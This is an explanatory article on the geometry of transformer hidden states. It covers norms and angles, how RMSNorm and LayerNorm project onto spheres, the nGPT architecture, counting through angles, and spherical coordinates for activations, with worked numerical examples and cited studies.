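# Angles, norms and spheres: geometric analysis of transformer hidden states

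## Hidden states, their length and their direction

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in any large model. Each layer changes this vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer. The symbol $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $d$ for its number of entries.

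A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is hard to understand one number at a time. Every nonzero vector has a length and a direction, which give a coarser description that is easier to follow. Researchers track both through the layers to find out what the model does with a token.

### From a token to a prediction

The path starts in the embedding matrix, a lookup table that holds one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. Meta's Llama-2 models, released in 2023, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The smallest has 32 layers and $d$ = 4,096, and the largest has 80 layers and $d$ = 8,192 (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024, *Do Llamas Work in English?*).

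Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other positions. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, then takes a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix. Each sublayer produces a vector with $d$ entries, which the model adds to the hidden state at that position.

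Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the *update* of layer $\ell$, meaning everything its two sublayers add, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell, \qquad h_L = h_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_L ,$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $L$ the number of layers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, start from the same sum. They reason that if a layer's output barely differs from its input, the model should survive the removal of that layer, and they look for such layers by measuring angles.

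Each sublayer adds its update to the hidden state, but that update depends nonlinearly on everything before it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, considers a researcher who adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state at a middle layer. Every later sublayer then receives a different input and produces a different update, so the last hidden state is not simply the old one plus $v$.

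After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector $h$ by the *unembedding*, a matrix with one row $w_t$ for each vocabulary token $t$. This gives each token a score, the *logit* $z_t = w_t \cdot h$, which is the dot product of the two vectors, or the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, logits of 2 and 1 would give probabilities of 73 and 27 percent.

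### Where normalization sits

One ingredient is still missing. Transformers contain normalization layers (LayerNorm or RMSNorm), which rescale a vector to a fixed length, up to some learned factors. *Transforming Rank* (2026) distinguishes three places for them: at the input of a sublayer, at its output, or on the residual stream after the addition. The main choice has been between the first and the last of these. With $F$ for a sublayer and $N$ for the normalization,

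$$\text{post-norm: } h \leftarrow N(h + F(h)), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } h \leftarrow h + F(N(h)).$$

The original transformer of 2017 was post-norm. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard and attributes the unstable training of post-norm models to exploding gradients (gradients are the derivatives that training uses to adjust the weights). *Peri-LN* (2025) attributes it to vanishing gradients instead, so the cause is still disputed. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) argues for a return to post-norm.

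The placement of normalization affects the length of a transformer's hidden states. A post-norm model rescales the residual stream after each addition, so its hidden states all have about the same length. In a pre-norm model, normalization never changes the stream directly, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, points out. The model rescales only the copy that enters each sublayer to a fixed length. The stream itself can grow or shrink, so its length is worth measuring.

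Some newer models normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists Olmo2, Gemma2 and Gemma3 among them. This limits how much a sublayer can add at once, but it does not rescale the stream itself.

Pre-norm models apply one more normalization after the last layer, just before the unembedding. Their logits therefore come from a normalized copy as well.

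Wendler and colleagues write that all hidden states of Llama-2 lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ because of RMSNorm. This holds for the normalized copies but not for the residual stream, because Llama-2 is a pre-norm model.

### Norm, direction and angle

Setting normalization aside, Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no "privileged basis". If someone rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that interacts with the stream to match, the model would behave identically. A single coordinate of a hidden state therefore need not mean anything. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, which is a good reason to prefer them to individual coordinates.

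The *norm* of a vector, $\|a\|$, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its *direction* is the vector divided by its norm. The direction has length 1, so it lies on the unit sphere. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is the dot product of their directions, and the *angular distance* is the angle with that cosine. For example, $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (8, 6)$ have norms 5 and 10 and directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, so their cosine similarity is 0.96 and their angular distance is about 16.3°.

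| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | $\sqrt{9+16}$ and $\sqrt{64+36}$ | 5 and 10 |
| Directions | $a/5$ and $b/10$ | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) |
| Dot product | $3\cdot 8 + 4\cdot 6$ | 48 |
| Cosine similarity | $48/(5\cdot 10)$ | 0.96 |
| Angular distance | $\arccos 0.96$ | 0.284 radians, or 16.3 degrees |
| The same, divided by π | $0.284/\pi$ | 0.090 |
| Euclidean distance | $\sqrt{(3-8)^2+(4-6)^2}$ | 5.39 |

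Papers report angular distance either in radians or as a fraction of π, and it is not always obvious which one they use. *FinerCut* (2024), a method for removing parts of a model, uses radians. Gromov and colleagues divide by π, so their values run from 0 for vectors in the same direction through 0.5 for perpendicular vectors to 1 for opposite ones. A reported distance of 0.2 is about 11 degrees on the first scale and 36 degrees on the second.

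One identity ties these quantities together. With $\theta$ for the angle between $a$ and $b$,

$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\|a\|\|b\|\cos\theta = (\|a\|-\|b\|)^2 + 2\|a\|\|b\|(1-\cos\theta).$$

The right-hand form splits the squared distance into one part due to the difference in length and another due to the angle. In the example, the difference in length accounts for 25 of the squared distance of 29, and the angle accounts for the other 4. For two consecutive hidden states, the formula shows how much of the update comes from a change in length and how much from a change in direction.

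Distance and angle can disagree about which vectors are most alike. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) have the same direction, so their angular distance is zero, but they lie 45 apart. The vector (4, 3) is only 1.4 away from (3, 4), but the angle between them is 16 degrees. *Group-SAE* (2024), which maps angular distances between the layers of the Pythia models, describes a value of zero as "equal activations". That is too strong, because activations with the same direction can differ in length by any factor. *FinerCut* identifies this insensitivity to length as a drawback of angular distance and also tries Euclidean distance.

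### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

Whether a cosine of 0.1 is large or small depends on what chance would produce, and that depends on the number of dimensions. For two random directions in three dimensions, every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely. In thousands of dimensions, almost all pairs of random directions are close to 90 degrees apart, so their cosines are close to 0.

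The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a short derivation of the typical cosine between two random directions. Drawing $d$ independent numbers from the same bell curve, centered at 0, and dividing the resulting vector by its norm gives a random direction. The squares of its $d$ entries sum to 1, and no entry has a special role, so each squared entry averages $1/d$. If we rotate the axes so that the first axis points along a second random direction, the cosine between the two vectors is the first entry of the first vector. Its average is 0, because positive and negative values are equally likely, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

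For $d$ = 768, the width of many smaller models, this spread (the standard deviation) is 0.036. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates that 99.7 percent of random pairs in that dimension have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108. For $d$ = 4,096 the spread is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of 90 ± 0.9 degrees. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore 2.8 standard deviations above the random-pair mean of zero in 768 dimensions and 6.4 above it in 4,096, although a correlation of 0.1 would usually seem negligible. In 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one random pair in a billion would have a cosine that large.

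The same holds for large collections of vectors. An exercise in *Mathematics of Data Science* bounds the dot products of all pairs among $n$ random points in the unit ball, with high probability, by $\sqrt{7\ln n}/\sqrt{d-1}$. For a thousand points in 4,096 dimensions, which form roughly half a million pairs, the bound is 0.11. So a space with 4,096 mutually perpendicular axes also has room for many more directions that are almost perpendicular to each other.

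Random vectors also have nearly equal lengths. If a vector has 4,096 entries drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, its norm is about 64 and varies by only about 1 percent from vector to vector. Large differences in norm between hidden states are therefore a sign of structure too.

These results describe random vectors, but trained hidden states are not random. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the same $1/\sqrt{d}$ law only for vectors whose average is zero. Suppose instead that every hidden state is the sum of one shared vector of length 1 and an individual random vector of length 3. The random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and to the shared vector. Any two hidden states then have a dot product of about 1 and squared norms of about 10, so their cosine is about 0.1. Compared with the random baseline,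 this looks like strong evidence that the two tokens are related, even though their individual parts are unrelated. Real hidden states are spread unevenly over directions, a property called anisotropy, so interpreting a cosine requires a baseline from the model itself.

*Relevance Supervision* shows one way to build such a baseline. The study tests whether text embeddings shift in a common direction when a language model's version replaces the human one. It first compares the observed alignment with the random-vector threshold of 0.108. It then reverses the sign of each shift at random and recomputes the alignment, repeating this a thousand times. This preserves the length of every shift and the lopsided shape of the embedding space, and removes only the shifts' common direction. If the original alignment still stands out from the recomputed ones, the lopsidedness cannot explain it.

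### Directions rather than points

Newcomers to transformers often picture tokens as points in space and prediction as a journey of the hidden state toward the nearest one. An early argument in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of models, holds that this picture is misleading and that token vectors are better seen as directions. The case rests on the formula for the logit, which contains no Euclidean distance:

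$$z_t = w_t \cdot h = \|w_t\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_t ,$$

with $\theta_t$ for the angle between the final vector and the row of token $t$. Take a token whose row is (0.6, 0.8) and a final vector $h$ = (3, 4). They lie 4 apart, and the logit is 5. Now stretch $h$ to (30, 40). The distance rises to 49 and the logit rises to 50. The vector has moved away from the token and scores higher on it.

Lengthening $h$ without changing its direction multiplies all logits by the same factor, so the ranking of tokens stays the same but the probabilities become sharper. For example, doubling logits of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 changes the probabilities from 73 and 27 percent to 88 and 12 percent. On this account, the direction of the final vector determines which tokens lead, and its length determines by how much.

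In pre-norm models, every sublayer and the unembedding operate on a normalized copy of the residual stream, so none of them can use its length directly. Length still has an indirect effect, because an update of a given size turns a longer hidden state less. An update of length 1 at right angles to the stream turns a hidden state of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but a hidden state of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees.

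However, the angle alone does not determine which token gets the highest logit, because the token rows also differ in length. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4) and two tokens have the rows (3, 4) and (8, 6). The first row points in exactly the same direction as the final vector, but its logit is 25, while the second token's is 48. Real rows differ far less in length. Wendler and colleagues find a mean norm of 1.52 in the largest Llama-2 model, with a standard deviation of 0.23. That is about 15 percent of the mean, which is still enough to change which token ranks first when the logits are close.

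How well a sphere describes a trained model has to be measured. How fast does the norm of the residual stream grow, and how much does each layer change its direction? Is a token's path through the layers fairly straight, or does it bend? Why are the angles between the hidden states of unrelated tokens so often small, when random vectors would be nearly perpendicular? Does the output change when an experimenter alters only the direction of a hidden state, or only its norm? And since an angle depends on the chosen axes and inner product, when can we learn anything about the model from it?

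## How normalization layers project hidden states onto a sphere

RMSNorm, the normalization in the Llama models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries the root mean square is $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, so

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

The output has the same direction as $x$ and always has length $\sqrt{d}$. All possible outputs form a sphere around the origin, with radius 64 if $d$ = 4,096.

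LayerNorm is the older operation, and GPT-2 uses it. It first subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, give this a geometric reading. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be the all-ones vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. After the subtraction the entries sum to zero. Their sum is also their dot product with $\mathbf{1}$, so the vector $x - \mu\mathbf{1}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$. Its length is $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, and dividing by $\sigma$ leaves a length of $\sqrt{d}$:

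$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\|x-\mu\mathbf{1}\|}.$$

*Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) adds that $\mu\mathbf{1}$ is the projection of $x$ onto the all-ones direction. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) uses this to describe layer normalization in three steps: remove the component along $\mathbf{1}$, scale what remains to unit length, and multiply by $\sqrt{d}$. The outputs therefore lie on a sphere inside the hyperplane of vectors whose entries sum to zero. With $d = 3$, the hyperplane is an ordinary plane and the sphere is a circle.

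The vector $x = (3, 1, -1, 1)$ has a mean of 1 and $d = 4$, so both operations send it to a point at distance 2 from the origin.

| Step | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Vector to rescale | (3, 1, −1, 1) | (2, 0, −2, 0) |
| Its norm | √12 = 3.46 | √8 = 2.83 |
| Output | (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) |
| Norm of the output | 2 | 2 |
| Angle between $x$ and the output | 0° | 35.3° |

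LayerNorm turns this vector a long way because $x$ starts only 54.7 degrees from the all-ones vector.

RMSNorm discards only a vector's length, so it gives the same output for (6, 2, −2, 2) as for (3, 1, −1, 1). LayerNorm also discards the mean, so it gives the same output for (13, 11, 9, 11) as for (3, 1, −1, 1). Brody and colleagues show that LayerNorm maps the plane spanned by $\mathbf{1}$ and a perpendicular direction $v$ to just two points, one along $v$ and one along $-v$. The exception is the all-ones line, where the formula would divide by zero.

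The learned parameters applied after normalization cannot restore this information. Gupta and colleagues contrast LayerNorm with batch normalization, which uses one mean and one variance per coordinate for a whole collection of vectors. A model can learn those numbers and undo the operation. LayerNorm computes a new mean and standard deviation for every vector, so no fixed set of parameters can store them all.

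### Gain, bias and epsilon

A normalization layer also multiplies each entry by a learned factor, the *gain* $g$, and LayerNorm adds a learned *bias* $\beta$. The gain stretches the sphere along some axes and shrinks it along others, making it an ellipsoid, and the bias moves its center away from the origin. With a gain of (2, 1, 1, 1), the RMSNorm output from the example becomes (3.46, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). Its norm rises from 2 to 3.61 and its direction turns by 13.9 degrees.

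Gupta and colleagues measured the combined effect in seven open models. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through each and recorded the hidden states before and after every normalization layer. The table gives averages over all layers for the normalization before the attention sublayer.

| Model | $\sqrt{d}$ | Norm before | Norm after | Turn | Angle to $\mathbf{1}$ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
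| GPT-2 XL (LayerNorm) | 40.0 | 237 | 21.4 | 30.5° | 101.5° ± 3.2° |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B (LayerNorm) | 45.3 | 812 | 6.7 | 49.1° | 89.6° ± 1.8° |
| Pythia-1.4B (LayerNorm) | 45.3 | 78 | 46.0 | 12.4° | 89.9° ± 1.8° |
| GPT-J 6B (LayerNorm) | 64.0 | 111 | 49.4 | 19.6° | 88.7° ± 1.7° |
| Pythia-6.9B (LayerNorm) | 64.0 | 216 | 79.7 | 11.0° | 89.3° ± 1.6° |
| Llama-2-7B (RMSNorm) | 64.0 | 44 | 26.2 | 17.1° | 89.5° ± 0.15° |
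| Llama-3-8B (RMSNorm) | 64.0 | 12 | 29.5 | 19.6° | 90.0° ± 0.15° |

Gupta and colleagues write that gain and bias modify the norm only "marginally", but their own measurements show large changes in most of the models. In GPT-Neo the average norm after normalization is 6.7, while the sphere's radius is 45.3. In both Llama models the average norm is less than half the radius, and only in Pythia-1.4B is it close to the radius. Within each model, the standard deviation of the norms is only 2 to 4 percent of the mean, so the normalized copies still have nearly equal lengths.

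RMSNorm without a gain does not change a vector's direction, so the gain must cause all of the 17 and 20 degree turns in the Llama models. The angle between two hidden states can therefore differ before and after normalization, and a researcher has to choose which one to measure.

In a pre-norm model, the normalized states still lie exactly on a sphere if we count the gain and bias as part of the sublayer. Each sublayer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$, so scaling each column of $W$ by the corresponding gain has the same effect as applying the gains to the input. The bias then adds only the constant vector $W\beta$.

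That constant can still matter. Molina examined the last LayerNorm of the smallest GPT-2 model, where the bias adds an amount to each token's logit that doesn't depend on the input. He ranked the vocabulary by the sum of this amount and the length of each token's embedding after applying the gain. The top five tokens were "the", the comma, "and", "a" and "in", so the final normalization layer appears to store some information about word frequency.

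Implementations also add a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. RMSNorm then divides by $\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d + \epsilon}$, and the output has length

$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2 + d\epsilon}},$$

slightly less than $\sqrt{d}$. With $\epsilon$ = 0.00001 and $d$ = 4,096, a hidden state of norm 12, the average in Llama-3-8B, ends up about 0.01 percent short of the sphere. A hidden state of norm 0.2 would reach only 70 percent of the radius. The sphere is thus an excellent approximation except for very short vectors.

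### Is there anything to remove along the all-ones vector?

Gupta and colleagues asked whether LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes anything substantial, since nothing about the all-ones direction suggests that a model should avoid it. The last column of the table shows that in six of the seven models, hidden states are already almost perpendicular to the all-ones vector before normalization, so subtracting the mean would remove little. These six include the Llama models, which never subtract the mean.

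GPT-2 XL is the exception, at 101.5 degrees, but even there the component along $\mathbf{1}$ accounts for only about 4 percent of the squared length. This component also has no effect on the model's output, because adding any multiple of $\mathbf{1}$ to a hidden state leaves the output of LayerNorm unchanged.

Random directions in such high dimensions are about 90 degrees apart, so the all-ones vector may be a direction like any other. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) tested this in a later version of the paper. They trained GPT-2-style models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, once with LayerNorm and once with RMSNorm, and kept everything else the same. At every checkpoint, the hidden states were on average 90 degrees from the all-ones vector and from two randomly chosen vectors.

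Gupta and colleagues conclude that mean subtraction is redundant and recommend RMSNorm, which takes less compute. The angles support this well for a trained model, where leaving out the subtraction would barely change the normalized vector. They don't show whether a model would train equally well without it, and for that Gupta and colleagues rely on the success of the Llama models. The largest model they measured has 8 billion parameters.

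### What the sphere does for attention

Brody and colleagues argue that both parts of LayerNorm help the attention sublayer, at least in small models. Attention compares a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from each available token and gives more weight to tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query. In their formulation, the normalized hidden states themselves are the keys, and the query absorbs the learned matrices. Mean subtraction therefore makes all keys perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$, so a query that points along $\mathbf{1}$ has a dot product of zero with every key and gives them all equal weight.

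Equal attention weights are useful for finding the most frequent token in a sequence. Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with $d$ = 8 on this task, ten times with mean subtraction and ten times without. In the models with mean subtraction, the queries turned toward the all-ones vector during training. The models without it also learned the task but needed three times as many steps.

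Rescaling the keys to equal length allows each one to have the highest dot product with some query. Take the keys (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). The third is the midpoint of the other two, so its dot product with any query is the average of theirs and can never be the single highest. Brody and colleagues call such a key "unselectable". Rescaled to length 4, it becomes (2.83, 2.83), and its dot product with the query (1, 1) is 5.66, against 4 for each of the others. This works in general because no point on a sphere lies between other points of the sphere. In a four-layer language model with $d$ = 8, between 32 and 51 percent of the keys in each layer were unselectable without rescaling, and none were with it.

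Eight dimensions is very few, and Brody and colleagues report that the effects are less evident in larger models. They suspect that in high dimensions a key rarely lies between the others anyway, and that a large model can learn other ways to compute an average. This fits the finding that Llama models do well without mean subtraction.

### Do hidden states live on a sphere?

Molina describes a transformer as a process in which "word particles" travel along the surface of a sphere, from one word to the next. The picture is attractive, and part of it is exactly right. In a pre-norm model, a sublayer $F$ receives only the normalized copy $N(h)$ of a hidden state $h$. Multiplying $h$ by any positive number $a$ leaves this copy unchanged, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$, so

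$$F(N(a h)) = F(N(h)).$$

This *scale invariance* also holds for attention, because its inputs from other positions are normalized too. Multiplying the hidden state at each position by a different factor would not change the sublayer's outputs.

The length of a hidden state still matters, because the model adds the sublayer's output to the original hidden state, not the normalized one. Stretching $h$ by a factor $a$ leaves the sublayer's output unchanged, so the next state is $a h + F(N(h))$ instead of $h + F(N(h))$. These two vectors generally point in different directions, because the same update turns a longer state less. Direction alone determines the logits only after the last layer, when no more updates follow.

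The hidden states of pre-norm models also vary in length. The average norms in the table range from 12 in Llama-3-8B, well inside its sphere of radius 64, to 812 in GPT-Neo, far outside its sphere of radius 45. Single tokens deviate much more. Gupta and colleagues recorded maximum norms of 549 in Llama-3-8B and 7,186 in GPT-2 XL. The norm also tends to grow with depth.

Molina's own measurements of the smallest GPT-2 support this. The token embeddings have an average norm of 3.96, so they lie deep inside the sphere, which has a radius of 27.7. Projecting them onto the sphere hardly changes their directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.999 between an embedding and its normalized version. An accurate description of a pre-norm hidden state therefore needs both a point on the sphere and a length.

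Post-norm models fit the claim better, since they normalize the residual stream itself after every addition. However, the gain also stretches the stream. We cannot move the gain into the next sublayer's matrix, because the model also adds the next update to the stretched vector. Successive hidden states therefore lie on ellipsoids with different shapes and centers.

The extra output normalization in Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models does not keep the residual stream at a fixed length. The sum of two updates of length 1 can have any length from 0 to 2, depending on the angle between them. *nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about normalizing at both ends of a sublayer, and proposes a model that keeps every hidden state on a sphere.

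### nGPT, a transformer built on the sphere

Loshchilov and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, call their design the normalized Transformer, or nGPT. It removes the usual normalization layers. Instead, it rescales every hidden state to length 1 after each sublayer. After each training step it also rescales the embeddings and the vectors that make up the weight matrices. The attention update is

$$h \leftarrow \text{Norm}\big(h + \alpha\,(h_A - h)\big),$$

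where $h_A$ is the output of the attention sublayer, rescaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is a learned step size with one value per coordinate. The MLP update has the same form. Each sublayer proposes a point on the sphere, the hidden state moves part of the way toward it in a straight line, and the rescaling puts it back on the surface.

For example, let $h$ = (1, 0), $h_A$ = (0, 1) and $\alpha$ = 0.2 for both coordinates. The step leads to (0.8, 0.2), and rescaling gives (0.97, 0.24), which is 14 degrees from the start. Moving a fifth of the way along the arc would have given 18 degrees, but Loshchilov and colleagues found the simpler straight step sufficient. In their trained models, the average step size was 0.20 to 0.25 for attention and 0.32 to 0.37 for the MLP. In a pre-norm model, how far an update turns a hidden state depends partly on the state's length, which can differ from token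 to token. In nGPT, the learned $\alpha$ replaces length in this role and has the same values for all tokens.

If hidden states and token rows all have length 1, every logit is a cosine between −1 and 1. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, no token could then get a probability above about 0.02 percent. nGPT therefore restores some magnitude by multiplying the logits by learned scale factors, and it uses similar factors inside attention and the MLP.

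In the first experiments, with models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, nGPT matched a standard pre-norm transformer with about 4 times fewer training tokens at a context length of 1,000 tokens, 10 times fewer at 4,000 and 20 times fewer at 8,000. Each training step took 80 percent longer at 4,000 tokens and 60 percent longer at 8,000, so the speedups in computing time were closer to 6-fold and 12-fold.

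Later work has found smaller advantages. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) compared nGPT with a standard transformer at 0.5 billion parameters, using its own code, and matched the officially reported losses (a measure of prediction error). The standard transformer in that comparison lacked nGPT's normalization of queries and keys. Adding it lowered the standard model's loss by 2.6 percent, so part of nGPT's lead may not come from keeping hidden states on a sphere. The paper's own, approximately normalized model reached a slightly lower loss than nGPT, but its speedup also fell short of the 4-to-20-fold range. Differences in data, training budget and code may explain some of the gap.

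In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), two of the original nGPT researchers, scaled the design to models with up to 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. These models combine attention with Mamba-2 layers, which process sequences without attention. The largest nGPT model reached the same validation loss as its unnormalized counterpart with about half the training tokens, at an overhead of about 6 percent. Across six model sizes, nGPT's final validation loss was 2.6 to 3.4 percent lower.

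The factor of two is valuable, but it was measured on sequences of 8,192 tokens, close to the length at which the first paper had reported a factor of 20. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because the architecture and the data had also changed. Loshchilov and Ginsburg changed the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule along with the normalization, and they did not test every component separately. There is good evidence that a language model can work well with all its hidden states on a sphere, but it remains unclear how much of the faster training is due to the sphere.

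### How a magnitude can survive as an angle

Although normalization removes the length of a hidden state, a model can still pass on a quantity such as a count by making a vector longer, provided the hidden state also contains something to compare that vector with. Suppose a hidden state has the form $A + nC$, where $n$ is a count and $A$ and $C$ are perpendicular vectors of equal length. Its angle to $A$ is then $\arctan n$, which is 0, 45, 63 and 72 degrees for $n$ = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Normalization changes the length of $A + nC$ but keeps this angle, so the count is preserved. Without $A$, normalization would map $C$, $2C$ and $3C$ to the same point.

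*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal et al., 2026) analyzes this mechanism in a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text. A special symbol marks the end of the text, and attention at this symbol computes a weighted average over all characters. The symbol contributes $A$, and each of the $n$ spaces contributes $C$. Letters contribute nothing if their embedding is a multiple of $\mathbf{1}$, because mean subtraction removes it. The average divides by the total weight, which grows with the length of the text, but this scales $A$ and $nC$ by the same factor, so LayerNorm cancels it.

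The steps between successive angles shrink quickly. From $n$ = 0 to 1 the vector turns by 45 degrees, from 9 to 10 by only 0.6. This is a problem for a readout that takes the dot product with one fixed vector and rounds the result to the nearest whole number, because it needs equal steps. The model can make the steps nearly equal by keeping $C$ much shorter than $A$. If $\omega$ is the ratio of their lengths, the angle is $\arctan(\omega n)$ and the readout, scaled up by $1/\omega$, gives

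$$\hat{n} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2 n^2}}.$$

With $\omega$ = 1, a count of 3 comes out as 0.95. With $\omega$ = 0.001, a count of 100 comes out as 99.50, which only just rounds to 100. At this smaller $\omega$, all counts from 0 to 100 lie within 5.7 degrees of each other, and the readout has to magnify the differences a thousandfold.

Magnification requires large parameters. Shaffy and colleagues work out how large the norms of the trainable vectors must become as the maximum text length $n_{\max}$ grows, for softmax attention with $d$ fixed.

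| Placement of LayerNorm | Required norm grows like |
|---|---|
| None | $n_{\max}$ |
| After attention, no gain or bias | $n_{\max}^{3/2}$ |
| After attention, learned gain and bias | $n_{\max}^{3/4}$ |
| Before attention, no gain or bias | no norm suffices beyond a length of order $e^{\sqrt{d}}$ |
| Before attention, learned gain and bias | $n_{\max}$ |

The model with the best result in the table discards length after attention. Without normalization, the average bunches high counts together because its divisor grows in direct proportion to the count. Normalization instead divides by the length of $A + nC$, which grows more slowly at first. When the contribution of the spaces is a tenth of that of the end symbol, it raises the average's divisor by 10 percent but the length by only 0.5 percent. The readout therefore needs a magnification of order $n_{\max}^{3/2}$ instead of $n_{\max}^2$.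 A learned gain and the readout vector share this magnification, so each needs a norm of only $n_{\max}^{3/4}$.

Training experiments confirm part of this. With a cap on all parameter norms, the longest text the model could handle grew with the cap at nearly the predicted rate, both without normalization and with plain LayerNorm after attention. With a learned gain, the model handled texts at least ten times longer than the other two versions for every cap of 100 or more. But the length grew more slowly than predicted, and at high caps the optimizer failed to find solutions that the theory guarantees exist.

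A readout with a separate output vector for each count avoids large norms because it only has to distinguish neighboring counts. For texts of up to 1,000 characters, a trained model of this kind spread the counts over about 97 degrees, while the model that rounds a single number spread them over about 0.01 degrees.

The theory covers one attention head with no residual connection and $\epsilon$ = 0, so it does not show how a full language model counts. Shaffy and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, a trained Alibaba model, the representations of neighboring high counts lie closer together than those of neighboring low counts. Either shrinking angles or attention's averaging alone would produce this pattern.

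## Spherical and polar coordinates for activations

Dividing a hidden state by its norm leaves a direction with thousands of entries. Spherical coordinates describe that direction by angles, much as latitude and longitude describe a direction from the center of the Earth. In $d$ dimensions, the coordinates are one radius $r$, $d-2$ polar angles between 0 and $\pi$, and one azimuth that covers the full circle. The conversion loses no information, and the result has $d$ numbers, as many as the original vector.

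The calculation goes through the entries of a vector $x$ in order. Let $r_k$ be the length of the part that starts at entry $k$, so that $r_1 = r$. Then

$$r_k = \sqrt{x_k^2 + \dots + x_d^2}, \qquad \varphi_k = \arccos\frac{x_k}{r_k} \;\; (k \le d-2), \qquad \varphi_{d-1} = \operatorname{atan2}(x_d, x_{d-1}).$$

The function $\operatorname{atan2}(b, a)$ gives the angle of the point $(a, b)$ in a plane, measured from the first axis. It uses the signs of both numbers to find the right quadrant. To go back, we split the remaining length at each step into the next entry and a new remainder:

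$$x_k = r_k\cos\varphi_k, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k\sin\varphi_k .$$

The last two entries are $r_{d-1}\cos\varphi_{d-1}$ and $r_{d-1}\sin\varphi_{d-1}$.

The vector (2, −1, 2) has radius 3. Its first entry is two thirds of the radius, so the polar angle is arccos(2/3), or 48.2 degrees. The remaining part, (−1, 2), has an azimuth of 116.6 degrees. If we swap the first two axes, the same vector becomes (−1, 2, 2). Its radius is still 3, but its angles are now 109.5 and 45 degrees.

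Unlike the angles in spherical coordinates, the angle between two vectors does not depend on the order of the axes. The vectors (2, −1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) are 63.6 degrees apart, and swapping the first two entries of both does not change that. Because the axes of the residual stream and their order are arbitrary, a single coordinate angle is not necessarily more meaningful than a single coordinate.

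### Most coordinate angles are close to 90 degrees

The first polar angle is the angle between the vector and the first axis. In three dimensions, all directions at an angle $\varphi$ from that axis form a circle of latitude with radius $\sin\varphi$, which is largest at the equator. In $d$ dimensions they form a sphere of dimension $d-2$ with the same radius, and its surface grows like the radius to the power $d-2$. For a random direction, the first polar angle therefore has the density

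$$f(\varphi_1) \propto \sin^{d-2}\varphi_1 .$$

For $d$ = 4,096 the exponent is 4,094. The sine of 88 degrees is 0.9994, but raised to that power it is 0.08, and for 85 degrees the result is 0.0000002. About 95 percent of random directions have a polar angle within 1.8 degrees of 90.

The later polar angles follow the same law with smaller exponents, because fewer entries remain.

| Angle ($d$ = 4,096) | Entries remaining | Density proportional to | Standard deviation |
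|---|---|---|---|
| $\varphi_1$ | 4,096 | $\sin^{4094}\varphi$ | 0.9° |
| $\varphi_{3997}$ | 100 | $\sin^{98}\varphi$ | 5.8° |
| $\varphi_{4087}$ | 10 | $\sin^{8}\varphi$ | 19° |
| $\varphi_{4094}$ | 3 | $\sin\varphi$ | 39° |
| $\varphi_{4095}$ (azimuth) | 2 | constant | uniform over the circle |

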